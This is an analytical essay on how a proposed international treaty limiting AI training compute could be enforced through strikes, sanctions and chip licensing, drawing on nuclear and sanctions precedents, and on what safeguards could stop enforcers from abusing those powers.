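Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 destroyed its target but led Saddam Hussein to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources. For years, many people had regarded the attack as a model of how to stop such a programme. Braut-Hegghammer found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards a nuclear option without a real weapons programme. Losing the reactor forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and the new programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb.

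Supporters of Israel's attack can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Nobody can know how soon Iraq would have had one if the reactor had survived. But French technicians and international inspectors had access to Osirak, and after the attack Iraq pursued a secret programme that Israel could not monitor.

The attack on Syria went better for Israel. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American intelligence later identified as an almost finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied that it was a reactor and cleared the site, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been one. Syria did not retaliate. Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, not to respond. There is no public evidence that Syria tried to build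 another reactor. It had depended on a foreign supplier for a single plant, and within four years of the attack it was in a civil war.

The Stuxnet malware attack on Iran's Natanz plant caused no deaths and started no war. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the malware, but its total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Researchers disagree about whether the sabotage delayed the programme by a year or hardly at all. Security companies discovered the malware in 2010, after which Iran could protect itself. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco.

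A country that buys all its chips abroad resembles Syria in 2007, because it could not easily start again if the coalition destroyed its chips and blocked replacements. A country with its own chip industry and thousands of researchers would be more like Iran, and could rebuild more easily.

### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

The Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger, and officials immediately disagreed about the damage. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a preliminary report, which leaked within days, that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild the main facilities, and in early July the Pentagon estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching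 some uranium again within months.

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Rebuilding a large underground plant takes years, but a government that still has its uranium, some centrifuges and its experts may be able to set up a smaller operation much sooner. Iran had already enriched 440 kilograms of uranium to 60%, which would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

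Nobody outside Iran knows where that uranium is. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the IAEA has had no access to the key nuclear sites since the strikes, and that in November 2026 it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In October, Grossi asked Iran at a Council meeting to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

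An attack can obstruct inspections. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day and they never went. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran argues that it can't discuss inspections while the United States threatens further attacks on the sites, according to Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran*. The argument suits a government with something to hide, but it has some merit, since inspectors' reports on what has survived could help an attacker choose targets. Iran has so far stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

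The strikes also failed to settle the matter for long. Iran responded in June 2025 by firing hundreds of missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel. Iran reported more than 1,000 dead. The fighting stopped after 12 days, but eight months later Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear sites. The new war began with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran responded by attacking the Gulf states, as GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* reports.

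Scher cites the 2025 strikes on Iran as evidence that governments will sometimes use force against a dangerous technology, though he said that August that he did not yet know how effective they had been. More than a year later, Iran has no known bomb and has lost large plants that took years to build. But the attackers have had to fight two wars, and inspectors have lost most of what they knew about Iran's programme. A compute coalition would face the same trade-off if a violator still had inspectors at some of its data centres.

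### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

The 2026 war also gave the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks commercial data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. According to GDN Online, this was the first time military action had disrupted a data centre of a major American technology company.

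Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon told customers the attacks had damaged buildings and cut power, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage. Amazon groups its data centres into zones that serve as backups for one another. This works if a fire or power cut affects one zone, but the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how this caused customers' ordinary recovery plans to fail.

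Repairs have been slow. At the end of April, Amazon still listed 37 services in the Emirates as disrupted and expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In September, it announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of the zones in the Emirates. Markovic reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) that some customers lost their data permanently. Amazon plans to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

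A few drones can therefore disable a large data centre for more than six months. But most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost much less, because much of their work was easy to move. According to Business Standard's *AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain, UAE cloud zone*, Amazon advised them to move it to other countries after the first zone failed in March, and most had done so by the time a second zone failed in April.

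A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's records because it needs thousands of advanced chips in the new location. A company with partners abroad might be able to rent them, but a state under embargo might have nowhere to move the run.

Iranian attacks have led the United Arab Emirates to revise its plan for an AI data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The original plan was for a single site of about 26 square kilometres with 5 gigawatts of capacity. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* reports that the project will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive facilities underground or inside mountains. Work continues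 on the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion.

This partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues, since the Emirates is not proposing to bury the whole project. It also supports their critics, because dispersal was an obvious response, at least as a plan. The Emirates is only protecting itself against a neighbour, but a network of smaller sites would be harder for inspectors to monitor as well as for an enemy to destroy. If governments come to expect attacks on data centres, they will probably build them in ways that make a compute limit harder to verify.

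### What would survive an attack

Bombing a data centre destroys chips, but the AI model itself sometimes matters more. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save their progress regularly during training. If they keep a copy elsewhere, they lose the machines and perhaps a few hours of work in an attack, and can resume training when they find more chips.

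Attacks therefore have to come early. An attack before training starts can prevent the model from being built, and one halfway through can delay its completion until the violator replaces its chips. Once the model is finished, an attack would come too late unless the coalition found every copy, because a few surviving chips could run any it missed.

Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Scher estimates that the leading AI companies employ 1,000 to 2,000 technical staff, and that there are perhaps 100,000 relevant experts if hardware firms and other companies are included. Most are civilians protected by the laws of war. Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, but killing AI researchers could not eliminate skills that so many people share and that companies have partly published. Offering researchers jobs elsewhere would be more humane and probably work better.

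How much dispersed chips matter depends on the threshold. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of a violator's 100,000 H100s. On the assumptions used earlier, the remaining 10,000 could still pass 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days. They would need about six years to reach 10^27 FLOP, compared with eight months for the full stock. Even an attack this successful would not enforce MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, though it could keep the violator from carrying out the largest runs for years.

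Force would work best together with an embargo, because a violator that could neither make nor buy advanced chips might not recover for a long time. That advantage does not apply against the United States, and it will shrink against China as China's chip industry grows.

### Attacking a state with nuclear weapons

The United States and China, which have the most AI computing power, both have nuclear weapons, as do Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor and on nuclear sites in Syria and Iran were all against states without nuclear weapons.

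Governments have considered attacking stronger opponents and usually decided against it. American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear facilities before its first test, but in September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack. In 1969, when China had a small arsenal, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union bombed Chinese nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never bombed them. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but feared a war that could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea.

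Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But both attackers were already at war with the country they struck, so these cases are weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a surprise peacetime attack on a project its leaders thought vital.

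Whether a threat to bomb such a country is credible depends on what the attacker believes about AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that coalition leaders think a forbidden project has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that an attack would halve this risk but carry a 2% chance of nuclear war. If they consider the two disasters equally bad, attacking reduces the total risk from 10% to about 7%. If they instead put the original danger at 1%, attacking raises the total risk to about 2.5%. Two governments could therefore disagree about whether attacking the same data centre made sense.

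That disagreement makes the threat less effective. A government that thinks its project is safe will expect others to see that bombing it would be reckless, so it may not believe even a sincere warning. The coalition would have to convince the violator that it feared the project more than a war. Sharing its evidence of danger early would help, and might even persuade the violator to stop.

Covert sabotage is a more believable threat against a nuclear power, because both sides can pretend nothing has happened. It might slow a project by months. But a great power could repair the damage, improve its security and continue, as Iran did after Stuxnet. It might also sabotage the attacker's data centres in return, including those the agreement allows. Force between the United States and China could therefore probably only delay a determined violator, unless the attacker was willing to risk a much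 larger war.

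## How enforcers could abuse their powers and what would restrain them

The powers a coalition needs to stop a violator would also let it spy on rivals, protect its own companies and punish governments over unrelated disputes. States have misused similar powers in arms control, trade and sanctions. The MIRI draft anticipates some of these abuses, but its main safeguards depend on the two governments best able to commit them.

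### Inspections used for spying

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. The UN had no intelligence service and Iraq was hiding evidence, so the commission borrowed inspectors, surveillance flights and listening equipment from governments. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that Iraq was partly right, because US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. According to The Washington Post, US intelligence had hidden equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system without telling the commission.

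The forces targeted by the eavesdropping guarded Saddam Hussein as well as his weapons, and their bases were among the targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and none returned for almost four years. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, so the spying was not the only reason for their absence, but it gave Iraq a good argument for keeping them out. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees.

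An inspector in an AI data centre might learn how a company trains its models, who its customers are and where its power supply is vulnerable. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement. But the Technical Body would pass inspection results, like everything else it received, to Washington and Beijing. A third country that admitted inspectors would therefore share whatever they reported with two foreign intelligence services.

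The sharing rule exists because neither superpower would trust a technical body that could hold back evidence. A narrower rule could meet that need by keeping model weights, code and customer data at the site and releasing only evidence about compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets the host check inspectors' equipment against an approved list when they arrive. A similar check for AI inspections would make it harder to bring in a hidden listening device.

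### Exceptions for friends

Many members of the NPT complain that the leading powers enforce it selectively. India never joined, and its 1974 nuclear test led the main exporting countries to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group later agreed not to supply reactors or fuel to countries that kept any nuclear plant closed to inspectors, but it exempted India in September 2008 at American urging. At the time, Iran, an NPT member, was under UN sanctions for enriching uranium. Arab governments make a similar complaint about Israel, which has never faced UN sanctions for its nuclear weapons. A 2015 conference to review the treaty ended without agreement after the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for talks on a Middle East free of such weapons.

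Supporters of the Indian exemption reply that it led India to open 14 of its reactors to inspection. An exception can therefore improve control over a state that would otherwise accept none. But other governments also learn from it that friendship with a great power matters as much as compliance.

A compute coalition would have many chances to favour its friends when granting exceptions. MIRI's proposal would let the Technical Body authorise specialised training runs, such as those for medicine or safety research. A friendly government might get permission for a large "medical" model while a rival waited months for an answer to a similar request. If the Technical Body had to publish the size, purpose and outcome of every request, a rejected applicant could at least compare its case with others. Fixing penalties in advance would also make unequal treatment easier to spot.

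### Services cut off for political reasons

A country that relies on foreign software can lose access to it because of a dispute it has no part in. In July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, then suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. Two months earlier, the Associated Press had reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

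The largest cut-off of an AI service so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its newest models. These were Mythos 5, the more powerful, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic disabled both for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first time the US is known to have used export controls against a particular frontier model.

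The US government feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to suspend access gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company said that other public models could find the same software flaws. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute.

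Some observers suspected a political motive for the June order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by blacklisting it as a supplier. The Pentagon's chief information officer defended the order as a matter of national security. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* calls the reasoning opaque and the motives hard to interpret, particularly after the earlier clash.

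The public evidence fits both explanations, and a coalition that withheld chip licences without giving reasons would face the same suspicion even when acting honestly. The coalition would also have far more power, because Anthropic's foreign customers could switch to another company's model, but a country whose chips had stopped working might have no alternative.

### Civilian deaths from sanctions

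In 2025 Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot estimated in The Lancet Global Health that sanctions imposed without UN authority were associated with about 564,000 deaths a year (range 368,000 to 761,000). They compared death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. The effect was largest for children under five, and for economic sanctions and sanctions imposed by the United States. They found no statistical evidence that UN sanctions raised mortality.

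Deaths caused by sanctions are hard to count because governments tend to sanction countries already suffering from war, repression or economic collapse, which also kill people. Rodríguez and his co-authors used several statistical methods to separate the effects of sanctions from these other causes, but none can do so with certainty. Weisbrot faced the same objection in 2019, when he and Jeffrey Sachs linked American sanctions to 40,000 deaths in Venezuela and the economists Ricardo Hausmann and Frank Muci answered that the country's collapse had begun years earlier.

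Data from sanctioned countries can also mislead. A 1999 survey suggested that half a million more Iraqi children had died since 1991 than earlier trends predicted, and many people blamed UN sanctions. Later surveys found no such surge. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated the original survey. The Lancet figure is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be many times too high for the harm to be negligible.

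Refusing to sell a country AI chips is unlikely to kill many people. Sanctions on its banks, oil and shipping are more dangerous, because hospitals then struggle to pay for imported medicine even when the sanctions exempt it. Since December 2022, a Security Council resolution has exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions. A compute agreement could include the same exemption from the start and require the coalition to publish data on food prices, medical imports and child deaths while its sanctions last. Members could then drop any measure that was hurting civilians but not slowing the training project.

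### Surveillance at home

After September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls to look for terrorists. A government oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law the government relied on had never authorised it. By then the collection had lasted more than a decade, and the public knew about it only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, had leaked documents in 2013.

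Limits on AI research could justify something similar. Scher and colleagues propose verifying a ban on such research through intelligence gathering, interviews and informants. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, which is a small group to watch. But useful ideas can come from outside this group, and Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, had 8 million users in April 2025. A government could claim that it had to read all these users' messages to find forbidden work, and then use what it found against journalists or political opponents.

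The hardware rules could also come to cover many more people. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, the coalition would have to cut the amount of hardware allowed without monitoring from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6 after three years to keep the same control. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so monitoring would then extend to anyone with two to six ordinary computers. After four years, it would extend to single machines. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and give this as a reason to restrict research instead, so their draft accepts closer supervision of researchers.

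Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments put enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices. The chips would report only what the owner had agreed to prove, so the owner would know what the monitors were learning and could refuse an illegal demand. The MIRI draft protects whistleblowers who report violations of the agreement, but it might not protect an official who revealed that her own government was using the agreement as cover for spying on its critics. Adding abuse by enforcers to the list of protected subjects would be an easy correction.

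### Who would keep the chips and the best models

A halt would freeze the present distribution of power. The United States and China could keep running their existing models while denying chips to governments that refused to join. Newcomers could not legally catch up, even if they joined the agreement. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under a limit of 10^24, no later entrant could use even a tenth as much computation to train a model. The draft doesn't require the owners of the older models to share them. American companies own most of those models, and the halt would protect these companies from new competitors for as long as it lasted.

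The two Council members would also control the rules. Under Article XIV, amendments would take effect as soon as both agreed. Other parties could recommend changes but not vote on them. Amendments to the NPT, by contrast, need the approval of a majority of all parties and bind only the states that ratify them. A country might join the MIRI agreement under one set of limits and later be bound by much stricter ones. If it objected, it could withdraw, but only by giving up its large chip clusters.

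Scher and colleagues answer that an unrestrained race would concentrate power far more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power, with little public oversight. A halt would leave time to build institutions that could govern such a system.

This is a strong answer to anyone who expects controllable superintelligence soon, since a cartel of two governments is less dangerous than a single laboratory with no equal. It also holds if nobody could control superintelligence, because everyone would then lose regardless of the balance of power. It is much weaker for people who think superintelligence is decades away or impossible. They would see the two largest powers taking control of a valuable technology to prevent something that might never happen.

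The answer also compares the draft with only one alternative, though an agreement that spread power more widely could prevent superintelligence just as well. Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council reflects where power already lies and can act quickly, and they would allow it to expand. These reasons support giving the United States and China a large role in enforcement, but they do not explain why other members should have no vote on amendments or on when to end the halt.

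The end of the halt could concentrate power most of all. The governments with the largest stocks of chips would decide when to lift the limits, and they would then be in the best position to build advanced systems. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. If the agreement committed members to such a project from the beginning and gave the other states a share in it, those states would have less reason to fear that the halt was a way to secure a permanent lead.

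### The safeguards in Article XII

Article XII of the MIRI draft contains most of the limits on sabotage, seizure and force. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such actions with or without a treaty, and that writing the power to take them into a treaty allows states to restrict it. The table shows who would apply each restriction and the main weakness in its wording.

| Safeguard | Who applies it first | Main weakness |
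|---|---|---|
| Necessary, proportionate and a last resort | The acting state | It may skip milder measures in an emergency |
| Public statement of purpose, targets and conditions for stopping | The acting state | It may delay the statement until "security permits" |
| No annexation, permanent occupation or pretext for regime change | The acting state | Temporary occupation remains possible |
| An end to the action once the threat is gone | The acting state or the coalition | The draft names no body to certify this |
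| Review by the Executive Council | The Council, afterwards | Either member can veto a finding, and there is no deadline |

At every stage before the review, the attacking state would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible, whether time was short and whether a strike was proportionate. It could also end the operation by declaring the threat over. If the target had surrendered its chips but the attacker wanted to continue, the target would need a certificate from the coalition to end the operation. If the Executive Council had to issue the certificate, an attacking superpower could block it.

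A review would restrain ordinary members better than leading ones. If Japan bombed a data centre without good reason, the Council could penalise it. If the United States did the same, the Council could not reach a finding without American consent. The procedure for complaints explicitly covers misuse of Protective Actions, but only members can use it, so a non-member whose data centre was destroyed would have to ask a member to complain on its behalf.

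The public statement would probably be the most useful of these safeguards, because other governments could compare the operation with its stated aims. Military aims tend to grow during a campaign. In 2011 the Security Council authorised force in Libya to protect civilians, and the NATO campaign continued until rebels had overthrown the government. Russia and China said that NATO had exceeded its mandate. A state that had publicly promised to destroy one cluster and leave would find it harder to justify a longer war.

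Members also keep some leverage because their promise not to retaliate covers only Protective Actions that are "measured" and meet the article's requirements. A government that considered a strike excessive could argue that its promise did not apply and impose sanctions without waiting for the Council. This is a check on an attacker that needs allies, though it could also divide the coalition during a crisis.

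### Courts and independent reviewers

Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, spent more than a decade challenging a sanction he could not contest at the UN. In October 2001 a Security Council committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets as required. He did not know the evidence against him. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself or obtain an effective review by a court. The court ruled only on the European law that carried out the UN's decision, not on the decision itself.

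The EU listed him again after giving him a short summary of the reasons. In its second judgment, in July 2013, the court held that the authorities must be able to support with evidence at least one reason sufficient to justify the listing. The UN committee had already removed him from its list in October 2012.

Cases like Kadi's led the Security Council to create an Ombudsperson in December 2009. Anyone on the al-Qaeda list can ask this independent official for removal. The Ombudsperson spends at least four months gathering information from governments and two more discussing the case with the petitioner before making a recommendation. At first, the committee that runs the list could ignore it. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members vote to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. More than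 60 people have left the list this way. The office has no authority over the UN's other sanctions lists, including the one for North Korea.

A compute coalition would need an ombudsperson to hear complaints from engineers and investors whose assets it had frozen, and national courts that could refuse to apply a sanction that lacked evidence. With court review, though, a developer might move its money to whichever member had the most sympathetic judges. Governments also sometimes refuse to show secret intelligence even to the UN Ombudsperson. If a member did the same, the coalition would have to choose between revealing a source and dropping the sanction.

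States would need a different body, such as a panel of technical and legal experts from countries outside the dispute. The main design question is whether the accused can block it. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, which investigates violations of the laws of war, needs the consent of the states concerned. It has existed since 1991 but carried out its first investigation only in 2017. A panel could instead review every Protective Action automatically within, say, 30 days and publish its findings. A superpower could not stop such a review, though the panel could not force it to change course. The 15-member council in the parallel draft on the If Anyone Builds It site could also condemn a great power by majority vote.

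### Expiry dates

Measures without an end date can outlast their purpose. The UN sanctions imposed on Iraq in 1990 continued until the Security Council voted to lift them in 2003, because the United States or Britain alone could keep them in place with a veto. The Council had learned from this by May 2000, when it limited an arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea to 12 months. Members who wanted to keep that embargo longer would have had to win a new vote.

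When sanctions have no expiry date, a member with a veto can block their removal. An expiry date lets that member end them instead, by vetoing renewal. The EU's sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all members agree to renew them, which has let Hungary bargain over each renewal. In December 2025 the EU used an emergency power to freeze Russia's central bank assets indefinitely, so that one government could no longer release them. A compute coalition could avoid both problems by making sanctions expire after six months unless a majority of members, excluding the target, voted to extend them.

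### Sharing the keys

If chips needed regular licences, who could abuse the system would depend on who signed them. Suppose five states or groups of states each held a key. The number of signatures needed to keep a chip running would also determine how many holders would have to refuse to sign before it stopped.

| Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Main danger |
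|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 5 | A single friend can protect a violator |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | Three holders can combine against the other two |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | Any holder can stop everyone's chips |

Aarne and Petrie favour something like the first row as protection against abuse, because a chip would stop only if every major state withheld its licence. Scher and colleagues mention the opposite arrangement as an option for discouraging withdrawal. American and Chinese officials would install kill switches in each other's clusters, and either side could permanently disable the other's. That would deter a government from leaving, but a leader who wanted to win an AI race could start one by disabling the other side's clusters.

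A model by Aarne and Petrie helps to show how dangerous this could be. Let staying in the agreement be worth 1 to a state, winning a race be worth V, and losing or catastrophe be worth nothing. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w the chance that the first state to defect wins an otherwise safe race, both sides have reason to stay in when

V × (1 − c) × w < 1

With V at 1.5 and c at 10%, the agreement holds as long as w is below about 74%. A party that would normally have a 60% chance of winning if it defected should stay in. If it could also switch off its rival's chips and raise that chance to 80%, it should defect. These values are only assumptions, but control over a rival's chips clearly makes cheating more attractive.

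To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring all key-holders to approve any new rule, which would expire after perhaps three months. If the key-holders could not agree on a replacement, a majority could extend the old rule, so no single government could shut down the industry by refusing to sign. With only three key-holders, two could still combine against the third. Smaller states could share a key as a bloc, which would give them a say they lack in the MIRI draft.

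Chips could also guarantee a minimum amount of computing that no authority could take away, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. Small clusters could run anything, and chips could always run models that the authorities had once approved as safe. A hospital could then keep running its diagnostic software during a dispute between governments. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a guarantee would be technically very hard to build into early versions.

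### Paying for mistakes

In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa medicine factory in Sudan. The US government said the factory was linked to chemical weapons and to Osama bin Laden, but the evidence turned out to be weak. The owner, Salah Idris, sued to recover assets that the United States had frozen, and the government released them in 1999 without defending its case in court. He never received compensation for the factory. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed his company's claim, ruling that judges could not second-guess the president's decision to attack.

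Article XII has no provision on compensation. Under the law of the sea, if a warship boards a foreign vessel on a suspicion that proves unfounded, and the vessel did nothing to justify the suspicion, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss. A compute agreement could apply the same rule to mistaken pauses, seizures and strikes, and pay claims from a fund that members had paid into in advance. An innocent company would not have to sue a superpower in that superpower's own courts. The fund could easily cover the chip time lost in a wrongful pause of a few days, but money could not make up for deaths in a mistaken air strike.

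Compensation would also make honest errors easier to admit. But if the acting state had to pay all of it, it might hesitate to pause a dangerous run. A common fund could cover mistakes made in good faith, and the acting state would pay only when it had ignored or invented evidence.

### How a target gets access back

Anthropic regained permission to serve foreign users 18 days after the June 2026 order, without having to pass any published test. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic's executives negotiated with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and other officials. Washington eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the rest four days later. Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to deter and address security risks, and to work with the government on standards for future models. Neither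 side explained what had changed technically, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A university in Kenya, without the money and access to senior officials that a rich American company has, probably could not settle matters this way.

American rules make it easier to restrict a foreign company than to lift the restrictions. A committee of government departments can add a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List by majority vote, but can remove it only by unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a company on the list after the others have concluded that it is harmless.

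Enforcers can also change their conditions after a target has begun to comply. The Security Council promised in 1991 to end its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met only its weapons obligations. Iraq then had much less reason to cooperate with inspectors.

A coalition should therefore ask for things that a target can prove. No government can show that it has deleted every copy of a model, but inspectors can count chips, enter a building and confirm that a cluster is under monitoring. Article XII partly follows this principle, because it would end Protective Actions after the verified surrender or destruction of the chips, possibly along with safeguards against further research. The draft sets no comparable conditions for ending the sanctions the Council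 can call for under Article XI. The following rules would fill that gap.

| Measure | What the target must show | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause of declared chips | Records that let inspectors confirm permitted use | Inspectors at the site | 3 days |
| Halt to chip deliveries after a refused inspection | Inspectors have had full access and found no breach | The Technical Body | 7 days after the visit |
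| Sanctions on a state for a forbidden run | The run has stopped and the chips are under monitoring | An independent panel, unless a large majority of members overrules it | 60 days after the request |
| Asset freeze on a person | The person has left the project or never belonged to it | An ombudsperson | 6 months |

If the decision-maker missed the deadline, the measure would lapse, unless the target had withheld records or access. After a serious breach, the coalition could restore access in stages, so that the target would always have something to lose if it cheated again. It might first renew licences for hospitals and other essential services, then allow the target to run existing models, and permit new chip imports only after a year of clean inspections.
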